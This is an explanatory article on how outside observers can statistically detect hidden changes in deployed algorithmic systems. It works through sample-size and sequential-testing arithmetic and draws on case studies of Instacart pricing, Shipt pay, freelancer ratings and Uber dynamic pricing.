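# Can users detect from outside that a deployed AI system's objectives have changed?

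## What outside observers can measure

A company can change an AI system after release by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adjusting the formula that sets a price or wage, or sending some requests to a different model. It may not tell the people who use the system or work under it. Outside observers see only the system's inputs and outputs, either their own or combined with other people's. Workers, users and researchers have used this evidence to find out whether a system had changed and what it was now optimising for.

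An objective is what a company builds, trains or instructs a system to achieve, as distinct from the behaviour that results. Goal drift is a change over time in what a system pursues, intended or not. Covert optimisation is the pursuit of an aim that nobody has disclosed to the people affected, whether the operator chose it or training produced it. A pricing system that began to favour profit over sales volume would be an example of goal drift, and also of covert optimisation if the company didn't disclose the change.

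### What a user sees and what stays hidden

Researchers who audit AI systems sort observers by their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

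Many users have less than black-box access. One strength of black-box auditing, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that auditors can choose their own inputs, including situations that have not yet come up. A chatbot user can do this, but a courier cannot make an app price the same trip twice and has to work with whatever jobs arrive. Developers are better placed than either because they can pay for an endpoint (an address where outside programs can reach a provider's model) and have a script send it the same thousand questions every day.

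An outside observer has access only to a deployed system's inputs, outputs and timing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an investigator would want after an incident: training data, weights, training settings, logs, the instructions in force at the time, the documents the system retrieved, and the configuration that routes requests. Getting anything beyond inputs, outputs and timing depends on the provider's cooperation, and no standard procedure for that exists.

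The closest thing a trained model has to a written objective is the reward used in training, a score that marks some outputs as better than others. Users cannot see this reward in ordinary use, and companies disclose little about training in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI developers disclose, found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use their main models and the effects of that use.

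The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a language model before the user's message, is sometimes public. Anthropic's *System prompts* page shows one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so a user who checks the public text for edits could miss a change to the instructions used in their own chats.

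Routing adds a further complication because one product name can cover several models, so two people comparing notes about an assistant may have used different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each conversation, and the company kept training that router on signals such as when users switched models by hand. During the rollout of GPT-6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users received a smaller model than paying ones. Subscribers who had earlier selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, and ChatGPT could still switch models for safety reasons or when a user reached a limit. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar fallback, which sends a narrow set of higher-risk requests to a less capable model.

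Users also cannot see each other's results. This is the only gap they can close without the company's help, by pooling their observations into one dataset.

### Detection, attribution and the objective

Someone who suspects a change faces three separate questions: whether something changed (detection), what caused it (attribution), and what the system is now pursuing (inference of the objective). An experiment with grocery prices shows that an observer can answer one of these questions and still be far from answering the others.

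In September 2025 researchers from three American advocacy and media organisations ran price tests on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. In each test, volunteers chose the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that about 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The tests compared prices across people rather than across time, but they still detected differences that no shopper could have detected alone.

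The researchers then tested whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the price a shopper saw, and found only small differences that chance could explain. This does not prove that personal traits played no part, since a modest effect would easily go undetected in 193 usable submissions spread over five tests. Instacart stated that it had assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and store, and had used no personal data. The screenshots are consistent with this explanation but could not have established it.

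The screenshots do not show the objective behind the prices. Instacart described the tests as a way for retailers to learn how sensitive shoppers are to price and where to invest in lower prices. In marketing Eversight, the pricing software company it bought in 2022, it had promised retailers 1% to 3% more sales and 2% to 5% more profit on each additional sale. For Target stores, Instacart said it had been working out how much to add to Target's public prices to cover its own costs. Shoppers saw the same kind of scattered prices at Target and Safeway, whatever the aim. Instacart ended all item price tests that December, Fortune (2025) reported.

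The more components an AI system has, the harder it is to identify what caused its behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents it consults, hostile instructions hidden in its input, a model update, or weak controls on the tool that executes transactions. The model's provider can test the training data directly, and the firm can search its logs. A regulator who has only the harmful outputs must build a stand-in for the system and experiment on that, with much less confidence in the answer. Casper and colleagues note that outside observers cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. Identifying the system's objective is harder still, because a formal result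 shows that behaviour alone does not determine an objective.

### Baselines, confounders and pooled records

Every claim of change needs a baseline, which can be the earlier behaviour, a published rule or a comparison group. In the grocery experiment, each shopper's basket served as a baseline for the others. To show change over time, somebody must have recorded the old behaviour while it lasted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers update models silently. Even an outsider who kept transcripts, dates and version labels cannot run the old system again.

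A confounder is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. The grocery researchers designed their tests to rule out several. Volunteers shopped at the same time, which ruled out price changes over the day, and the Safeway tests used in-store pickup, which ruled out delivery costs. One group shopped from a single conference room, so location could not explain the differences among them. Before-and-after comparisons rarely allow such control. Users of an assistant learn what it is good at and bring it harder work, and a worker's pay varies with the season. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

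Pooling data introduces selection bias, because the people who contribute differ from those who do not. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners recruited largely among members of Consumer Reports, all of them comfortable with video calls and screenshots. They could use 193 of 437 submissions, and they acknowledge that the pool does not represent the American population. Two accurate screenshots are enough to prove that one store showed two prices for the same eggs, whoever took them, but selection bias can distort an estimate of what typical families lose. Groundwork Collaborative extrapolated from the average spread in basket totals, about 7%, to a cost of roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four. Instacart objected that this treated one unusual basket and a set of short, random tests as a year of consistent results. The objection is reasonable, since a household randomly shown higher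 prices one week may be shown lower ones the next.

### How many observations a comparison takes

Even an unchanged system gives varying results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs of one model on the same test can differ by more than the gap between two rival models' published scores, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models. An observer therefore needs a two-sample test, which assesses statistically whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

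Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can give a false alarm, a report of change when the system has not changed. By convention researchers accept a 5% chance of that, which they call the 5% significance level. It can also miss a real change. Statistical power is the probability that the test reports a change of a given size when the change is real, and the usual target is 80%. Each convention corresponds to a distance on the bell curve, 1.960 for the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power, as listed in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers. Rounded and added they make 2.8, and the square of 2.8 is 7.84. For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, at a rate p₁ before the suspected change and p₂ after it, the number of observations needed in each period is

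n per period = 7.84 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The bracketed term measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the size of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as much data.

Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of requests in one period and 12% in the next. Then p₁(1−p₁) is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and p₂(1−p₂) is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Their sum, 0.1956, times 7.84 gives 1.5335. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, yields 3,834. The observer would therefore need about 3,800 observations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing it. Larger differences require far fewer observations. *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older adults in Uganda, used the same formula to plan for a contrast between 70% and 20%, and arrived at 12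 people per group.

A person who makes 20 requests a day would need more than six months before the change, and as long again after it, to collect 3,834 observations in each period. About 190 people pooling their requests could collect that many in a day. But the formula assumes independent observations, and 20 requests from one person resemble each other more than 20 requests from 20 people. Planners of medical trials correct for this with a multiplier called the design effect. *An informed shared decision making programme on the prevention of myocardial infarction*, a trial protocol, gives it as 1 + (m−1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ICC measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 requests per person and a modest ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the pool must grow from about 190 people to about 370 if different people supply the two periods.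 Following the same people through both periods avoids much of this increase, because each person serves as their own baseline.

*evalci* notes that when a test puts the same question to a model many times, the properly calculated error can be more than three times the naive one. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting a threefold increase takes nine times as much data.

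More data can make up for much of an auditor's missing access, at least when the auditor is estimating a rate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and then trained a second network to estimate the gap. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than deeper access to the classifier did. Access was decisive in another of their experiments, where the auditor had to judge whether a developer had reported the model's real response or substituted its response to a different input. The classifiers were tiny and their data synthetic, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But the contrast makes sense, because collecting more outputs makes the estimate of a rate more precise but helps little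 if those outputs are not the real ones.

### When a change touches only some interactions

Companies often apply a change to only one group of users, kind of request or region. If the same rise from 10% to 12% affects only a tenth of interactions, the overall rate becomes 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 10% = 10.2%. The bracketed term in the formula changes little, to 0.1816, but the difference, which is squared, falls from 0.02 to 0.002. The required sample therefore rises to about 356,000 observations per period, 93 times as many as before.

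If a change of size d affects a share s of interactions, the overall rate moves by s × d, and the denominator of the sample-size formula becomes s² × d². The variance stays nearly constant, so the required number of observations grows roughly as 1/s². An observer who can identify the affected interactions needs far fewer observations. They still need about 3,834 affected interactions per period, which means searching through about 3,834/s interactions.

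| Share of interactions affected | Overall rate after the change | Observations per period, all interactions mixed | Interactions to go through if the affected ones are identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 50% | 11% | 14,700 | 7,700 |
| 25% | 10.5% | 57,700 | 15,300 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 356,000 | 38,300 |
| 5% | 10.1% | 1,417,000 | 76,700 |

Companies that run experiments on their own users know this effect well. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on such experiments, gives the rule of thumb that analyzing only affected users cuts the variance by a factor of about 20 when 5% are affected, close to the ratio in the table's last row. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), working at LinkedIn, showed algebraically in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* that adding unaffected users weakens the signal. They also found that about a tenth of LinkedIn's experiments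 that analyzed only affected users used to be biased, often because the change itself altered who ended up in the group under study. In one, a better job-recommendation model led some members to look at more job pages. LinkedIn's software then reclassified them as active job seekers, which removed them from an experiment meant for passive ones.

LinkedIn's engineers at least knew which users could have been affected by the change. An outside observer has to guess where a change might show up, and may try long tasks, then short ones, then requests made on weekends, then requests in Spanish.

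### Many measures and repeated checks

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a change. With twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one reports a change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With ten tests it is 40%, a figure calculated in *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*, a paper on the analysis of biological measurements. Measures of one AI system tend to move together, which lowers these figures somewhat, but an observer who tracks speed, length, tone, refusals and a dozen other things will sooner or later find one that appears to have changed even when nothing has.

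The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty measures, the threshold for each is 0.25%. This raises the 7.84 in the formula to about 14.9, so detecting the rise from 10% to 12% takes about 7,300 observations per period instead of 3,800. An observer can also use one batch of data to find a suspicious measure and a fresh batch to test that measure alone.

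Checking a single measure repeatedly also produces false alarms. Users who suspect a change seldom fix a sample size in advance. They look every day and stop when the numbers seem convincing. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation of this habit, using surveys in which respondents choose between two profiles and the true effect is zero. An ordinary test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, raised at least one false alarm in about 35% of the simulations. Each of the 241 checks shared most of its data with the one before. If they had been independent, the figure would have been near 100%.

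A sequential test lets an observer check the results repeatedly as data arrive. It sets a stricter standard at each look, so that the chance of any false alarm across all the looks stays within 5%. In the same simulations, the sequential version stayed below that level. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed the idea for companies whose staff watch experiments on live dashboards. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe built into its commercial software.

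This can work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, without ever borrowing, bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the system had not changed. If the system is unchanged, her chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most one in twenty, however long she plays and however she bets. So she can count her money after every observation and raise the alarm when it reaches twenty dollars. On any given day she needs stronger evidence than someone who had planned a single test for that day, but she does not have to know beforehand how much data she will need, and a large change can set off the alarm early.

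## Shipt shoppers who pooled pay records, and freelancers who tested alone

A published rule is the most exact baseline an outside observer can have, because anyone can calculate what the system should have done and compare that with what it did. Workers on two online platforms could do this, at least roughly, until the companies switched to secret rules. Shoppers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, pooled their pay records and used the old rule to identify the orders that Shipt had paid under the new one. Skilled freelancers on the other platform experimented with their own ratings but could not confirm what they thought they had learned.

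### How the Shipt Calculator worked

Until early 2020, Shipt paid its shoppers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order earned $8.75 before any tip. Shipt, which is owned by Target, then began moving shoppers to an unpublished formula that workers called V2. Its chief communications officer said in Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that the new model better reflected the effort of an order, including driving time, peak shopping periods and the number of products. Shipt also said that average base pay had stayed consistent, but many shoppers reported earning less.

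Shipt's app showed shoppers their past orders but gave them no way to export the list. Organisers among the shoppers began asking for screenshots and typing the orders into a spreadsheet, which took hours for each person. They and Coworker.org, a non-profit worker organisation, then worked with Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, to automate the job. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the result, a text-message service called the Shipt Calculator.

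A shopper texted screenshots of their pay history to a phone number. Software converted each image to text and extracted the value of the groceries, the pay, the tip and the delivery date. It then calculated the pay for each order under the old formula, and labelled the order V1 (old formula) if the result matched the actual pay or V2 (new formula) if it didn't. After sending at least ten orders, a shopper could text "PAY" to learn how many of them Shipt had paid under the new formula, and what the pay would have been under the old one.

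One shopper delivered $170.03 of groceries on 12 September 2020. The old formula, 7.5% of the order plus $5, gives $17.75, which is what Shipt paid. Another shopper delivered $187.55 of groceries on 28 September. The old formula gives $19.07, but Shipt paid $14.00, about 27% less.

### Why a single order can reveal the change

The old formula had no random element, so it could not have produced a payment of $14.00 for $187.55 of groceries. Unless the software misread the screenshot, that order alone shows that Shipt used a different formula.

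Without a known formula, a shopper could only have compared average pay before and after the suspected change, and orders vary widely in size. Calacci and Pentland report a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $4.80 under the old formula and $5.15 under the new one. The sample-size formula for averages has the same form as the one for rates, with the squares of these two numbers in the brackets. Suppose a shopper's pay fell by $1.24 an order, a tenth of the old average of $12.36. If their orders varied as much as those in the pool, an 80% chance of detecting the fall would take

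n per period = 7.84 × (4.80² + 5.15²) / 1.24² ≈ 253 orders

An average order took 1.1 hours, so the shopper would need about 280 hours of work before the change and as many after it. Even then, the fall might only mean customers had started placing smaller orders. Recalculating the pay removes that confounder, because both amounts are for the same groceries.

The old formula also let the Calculator classify each order separately, so it didn't need a rollout date. Some shoppers had V2 orders as early as February 2020, others stayed on the old formula until the autumn, and a few went back and forth between the two. By June, more than half of the pooled orders were V2. Calacci and Pentland give the official rollout date as both 15 September and 15 October, while Coworker.org (2020), in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, says Shipt completed the rollout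 on 30 September. Comparing pay before and after any of these dates would have counted many V2 orders as old ones. If half of the "before" orders were already V2, the comparison would show only half of the real difference, and detecting it would take four times as many orders.

### What happened to pay

By October 2020 the Calculator had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. After removing doubtful records and anyone with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Of these, 2,152 matched the old formula and 3,119 did not.

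On average, the new formula paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old one would have. But 42% of workers earned less under it, and half of those lost at least 10%. Shipt's statement about average pay was therefore consistent with the complaints. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that the shoppers were mistaken.

Comparing actual payments would have been even more misleading. Pay averaged $12.36 per order under the old formula and $13.58 under the new one, a gap of $1.22. That is more than twice the recalculated gain, probably because the two groups of orders differed in size and came from different mixes of workers.

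The losses also fell on the same people week after week. Coworker.org quoted an argument from Calacci's report that if the new formula were merely bad at estimating effort and made random errors, low payments should have been spread evenly across workers. The pattern suggests a persistent cause, but it doesn't show that Shipt singled anyone out. The old formula rewarded expensive groceries, while Shipt said the new one rewarded effort. A shopper whose customers lived near the store and bought a few costly items could lose money every week under such a formula without being targeted.

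Calacci and Pentland could not test this explanation because the screenshots contained no driving distances or item counts. Beyond the screenshots, they knew only the workers' locations, and they found no link between a worker's state and the change in pay. The data therefore show that the formula changed and that some shoppers earned less under it, but not which feature of their work was responsible.

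### Limits of the pooled records

Organisers recruited shoppers through worker forums, social media and word of mouth, as part of a campaign for transparent pay. People who thought they had lost money had more reason to take part. If the 140 workers had been a random sample, the share of all shoppers who lost pay would probably lie between about 34% and 50%. That range accounts for chance but not for selection bias, so the 42% is a poor estimate for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. The bias matters much less for the finding that particular shoppers lost money, because that finding is based on their own orders.

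Errors in reading the screenshots mattered because any mismatch with the old formula counted as V2. The software sometimes dropped a digit and read a $16 payment as $6, which would have looked like a $10 pay cut. Calacci and Pentland therefore kept an order only if its pay and tip were consistent with the total payment on the screenshot. This check could not catch a mistake in the value of the groceries. If the software had read $170.03 as $17.03, the old formula would have given $6.28, and an ordinary payment of $17.75 would have looked like a large raise.

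They also excluded orders worth more than $500 and payments above $55 before tips. The old formula pays $42.50 for $500 of groceries, so any payment above $55 for an order of $500 or less would have looked like a raise. Excluding these payments may have tilted the results slightly towards losses.

The estimates of hourly pay are much rougher. Calacci and Pentland measured each shift from a worker's first delivery of the day to the last, and found that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. That time includes breaks and any work for other apps, so the method tends to overstate working hours and understate hourly pay.

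Earlier figures from the project came from different samples. In October 2020 Coworker.org described a database of 6,503 records from 213 shoppers and reported that 41% were earning less, by 11% on average. Calacci's *Bargaining with the algorithm* gives the same percentages for 94 workers who had sent 3,475 records since 20 August. Both samples came from the same collection effort as the 2022 paper's 140 workers, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

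Both early reports added that 60% of shoppers had earned less in the most recent week, and Coworker.org raised the possibility that Shipt was still adjusting the formula. Comparing pay with the old formula can't show whether it was, because once Shipt had moved everyone to V2, practically every order would fail to match the old formula whether or not the company had changed V2 again. Detecting a second change would require a statistical comparison of V2 payments over time, complicated by different groceries and possibly different contributors each week.

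The company's objective is just as hard to infer from the records. Shipt said it wanted to pay for effort, while some shoppers believed it wanted to raise profits at their expense. The higher average is evidence against an immediate across-the-board pay cut. But The Shipt List, a shoppers' group, worried that a secret formula would let the company lower pay later without telling anyone, and the higher average doesn't rule that out.

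Calacci has since worked on a larger tool for rideshare drivers. In *FairFare*, Calacci and Rao (2025) worked with a Colorado union to collect data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months, in order to estimate the platform's share of each fare. The data cover about 1,700 trips per driver, so they are detailed for those 45 people but provide limited information about drivers in general.

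### Freelancers and the secret rating

Hatim Rahman, who studies organisations at Northwestern University, spent more than three years researching a platform where clients hire freelancers for skilled work. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. His later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), draws on 118 interviews. He calls the platform TalentFinder in an excerpt published by Fast Company Middle East, *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*.

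When Rahman joined, the rating system was fairly transparent. Gaskell writes in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that clients scored each project, and higher-value projects counted for more. But freelancers could easily game the system, and nearly all had close to five stars, so the rating was of little use to clients. The platform replaced it with an algorithm whose criteria it did not disclose. In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman writes that when a project ended under the new algorithm, some freelancers' ratings rose, some fell although the freelancers knew of nothing that had gone wrong, and some did not change.

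These freelancers faced a harder problem than the Shipt shoppers. They already knew the rating had changed and wanted to know what it now rewarded. Recalculating their old score would have shown only that the new rating did not follow it.

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their ratings, while others limited their activity on the platform. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who depended on the platform for income tended to experiment if their rating had recently fallen and to limit their activity if it hadn't. Rahman also describes dependent freelancers with falling ratings who tried to persuade clients to work with them outside the platform, which could get their accounts suspended.

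Freelancers who believed they had worked out the algorithm struggled to confirm it. Either the algorithm had since changed, or other people had different experiences with it. The most experienced and successful freelancers did no better than the rest. Rahman (2019), in his doctoral dissertation *Invisible cages*, calls the resulting behaviour "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had affected their success.

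### Why a few projects cannot reveal a rule

Chance alone can produce such beliefs. Suppose a rating rises after half of all projects, whatever the freelancer does. She starts sending clients daily progress reports, and her rating rises after each of the next four projects. The probability of this is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so she may feel confident that the reports work. But if she tries six useless habits in turn, on four projects each, the probability that her rating rises all four times for at least one habit is 32%. If 1,000 freelancers each try one useless habit on four projects, about 60 will see their rating rise every time, and they are the most likely to recommend the habit to others.

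A habit that really works is also hard to recognise. Suppose daily reports raise the chance of a rating increase from 50% to 70%, which would be a large effect. The sample-size formula gives

n per group = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.20² ≈ 90 projects

She would need about 90 projects with daily reports and 90 without. At two projects a month, the test would take seven and a half years, and the platform could change the algorithm in that time.

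The timing of the experiments makes them even harder to interpret. If a freelancer tries something new just after her rating falls, and bad luck caused part of the fall, the rating will tend to recover even if the new habit does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It would have made whatever the freelancers in Gaskell's account tried look more effective than it was.

Freelancers could also lose work by experimenting. Rahman writes in the Fast Company Middle East excerpt that TalentFinder's algorithms controlled how visible freelancers and clients were to each other. To test whether quick replies matter, a freelancer would have to reply slowly to some real clients. If her rating fell, she could lose income and the projects she needed to continue the test. In a separate study of rating scores, described by the Journal of Management Studies, freelancers had accepted lower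 pay in exchange for good reviews. Shipt shoppers didn't risk their pay in this way because they sent in records of work they had already finished, though one who spoke to Gizmodo withheld her surname for fear of reprisal.

By pooling their results, 180 freelancers could have collected the data in weeks, with each contributing one project. They would have had to choose at random who sent daily reports, because otherwise those who did might mostly have been people whose ratings had just fallen. The result would also have been an average, which could mislead individual freelancers if the algorithm treated them differently, as some suspected. And if the group had succeeded and shared what it learned, freelancers could have started gaming the rating again, giving the platform a reason to change it.

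## Uber drivers and the change to dynamic pricing

UK Uber drivers' pay once followed a rule almost as easy to check as Shipt's old formula. A trip's price depended on its distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Uber now set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both amounts depended on the route, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger would cancel, and other factors that Uber did not disclose, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

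Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver asked anyway and learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Under the old 25% commission, the driver would have received £48, so that one answer was enough to show that the commission had changed. But drivers could not collect such answers regularly without breaking Uber's rules, and the app did not show them how Uber split fares.

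### Recovering the fares through data requests

Data protection law in the UK and the EU lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests on behalf of Uber drivers who signed up. Binns and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, worked with the group for two years and analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

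Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. Passengers' fares and drivers' payments were in separate tables, with no trip number to link them, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. They then divided the payment by the fare to get the driver's share of each trip. In records from before 2022, Uber's commission always matched the official rate, 20% before 2021 and 25% afterwards, which suggests the fare data were reliable for those years.

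From February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare contained something else, and the commission charges disappeared. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time, partly to comply with a Supreme Court ruling that its drivers were workers rather than independent contractors. Drivers and passengers confirmed that the real fares returned in February 2023, which was when dynamic pricing began. The researchers therefore could not calculate Uber's share of fares for the year before dynamic pricing.

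The gap matters because the date of the change is disputed, and the missing records are the ones that could settle it. Worker Info Exchange International, in *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, dates variable commissions in the UK to 2022. If that is correct, the Oxford study's "before" year already included some trips under the new rule.

### Lower pay and longer waits

In the year before dynamic pricing, drivers earned an average of £22.20 for each hour they were logged in and available for work. In the year after, they earned £19.06, a fall of 14%. Both figures are adjusted for inflation, but drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance, are not deducted. The hours include waiting time, which an employment tribunal had ruled was working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, and by that definition hourly pay fell 3%, from £37.01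 to £35.91.

Dividing pay per available hour (£22.20) by pay per hour of paid work (£37.01) gives 0.60, so drivers had spent roughly 60% of their available time on paid work. The same calculation for the following year gives 53%. If the proportion had stayed at 60%, pay per available hour would have fallen only to about £21.50, so longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall.

Waiting time depends on how Uber allocates trips, but also on how many passengers want rides and how many drivers are competing for them. Drivers at a workshop with the researchers blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. Recruiting them would have been Uber's decision, but the extra drivers would have lowered hourly pay even under the old pricing formula.

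New drivers also complicate the averages, because those who joined after the change earned more per hour than the others. Binns and colleagues therefore followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which can be true only if these two figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation. The researchers do not say whether they are.

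Individual bad luck cannot explain the losses. If each driver had been equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, the chance of 93 or more losing would have been less than one in a billion. But the calculation does not rule out a weak year for demand, which would have reduced almost everyone's pay at once because the drivers worked in the same market.

Like Shipt's new formula, the change left some workers better off and others worse off. The groups of 93 and 21 drivers had similar earnings before February 2023, but their earnings diverged afterwards and partly converged towards the end of 2024. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell guarantees that the two groups separate, and regression to the mean then brings them closer together.

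### How the mean hid the new rule

An Uber spokesman told the BBC that the company's share had "remained stable for many years" and that very high cuts on some trips disappeared when averaged over a week. The mean in the records supports his claim, since drivers' mean share under dynamic pricing was still 75%. But their median share was 71%. Drivers received only 50% to 60% of the fare on many trips, and more than the passenger had paid on others. Only 46% of drivers averaged 75% or more.

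Five invented trips with the same mean and median show how this can happen:

| Passenger's fare | Driver's share | Driver's pay | Uber's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 60% | £24.00 | £16.00 |
| £30 | 65% | £19.50 | £10.50 |
| £20 | 71% | £14.20 | £5.80 |
| £10 | 79% | £7.90 | £2.10 |
| £5 | 100% | £5.00 | £0.00 |
| **Total: £105** | **Mean: 75%** | **£70.60** | **£34.40** |

A fixed 25% commission on these trips would have given Uber £26.25. Uber receives £34.40, or 31% more, even though its mean share is still 25%. This is because the mean gives a £5 trip the same weight as a £40 trip, and Uber takes its largest percentages from the expensive trips. In the real records, Binns and colleagues also found that Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

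They also calculated Uber's surplus, what passengers paid minus what drivers received, per hour on a trip. It rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Dynamic pricing probably did not cause all of this increase. They do not report adjusting the surplus figures for inflation, and the earlier period includes 2020, when Uber's commission was still 20%. Raising the commission from 20% to 25% would by itself have increased Uber's cut of the same fare by a quarter.

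The variation between trips is stronger evidence, because a fixed commission would have split every fare in the same proportion. An observer who tracked only the mean could have seen no change, even with data from all 1.5 million trips.

In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average cut for each week, but not for each trip. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees before calculating this figure. Binns and colleagues subtracted neither, because Uber had chosen to offer the discounts and they could not link the fees to particular trips.

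### Telling a new algorithm from a changed world

Drivers complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained linear regression models to estimate a trip's pay as a weighted sum of more than 60 features, including distance, duration and time of day. They trained each model on one year's trips and then used it to predict the pay for another year's.

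The researchers scored the predictions with a measure called R². A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average payment every time scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than guessing the average.

| Year used for training | Year predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2020 | −0.05 |
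| 2018 | 2020 | 0.78 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

The model trained on 2022 data scored −54 on 2023 data, meaning that its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. This failure alone is not clear evidence of a new pay algorithm, because the model trained on 2019 data also failed on 2020, when the pandemic struck. Far fewer people were travelling, and the trips that remained may have differed from those of the year before. Someone monitoring only the quality of the predictions would have raised an alarm in both years and could not have known which failure Uber had caused.

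Even the 2020 failure may not be due only to the pandemic. Worker Info Exchange International writes that in 2020 Uber began introducing upfront pricing, in which it fixes a price before each trip, in the UK and other European markets. If so, the algorithm changed at about the same time as the pandemic began.

Some of the other scores fit neither explanation. A model from 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024 data, but it should have done badly if dynamic pricing had overturned the relationship between a trip's features and its pay. A model from 2018 scored 0.78 on 2020 data, which is also too high if the pandemic had overturned that relationship.

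A score as low as −54 often means that some feature took values that were rare or absent in the model's training data, so the model predicted absurd payments. The fare field changed meaning in both February 2022 and February 2023. If it was among the 60 features, those changes could have produced the low score, which would then be a false alarm caused by Uber's record-keeping.

Training on more years of data helps to distinguish the two failures. A model trained on all the data up to 2019 scored 0.83 on 2020, but a model trained on everything up to 2022 still failed on 2023, with a score of −3.1. The 2023 data were therefore unusual in a way that more history did not fix, though the test can't show why. Models trained and tested on trips from 2023 scored 0.86, so pay under the new system was still predictable from the features of a trip, and drivers might eventually learn the new patterns.

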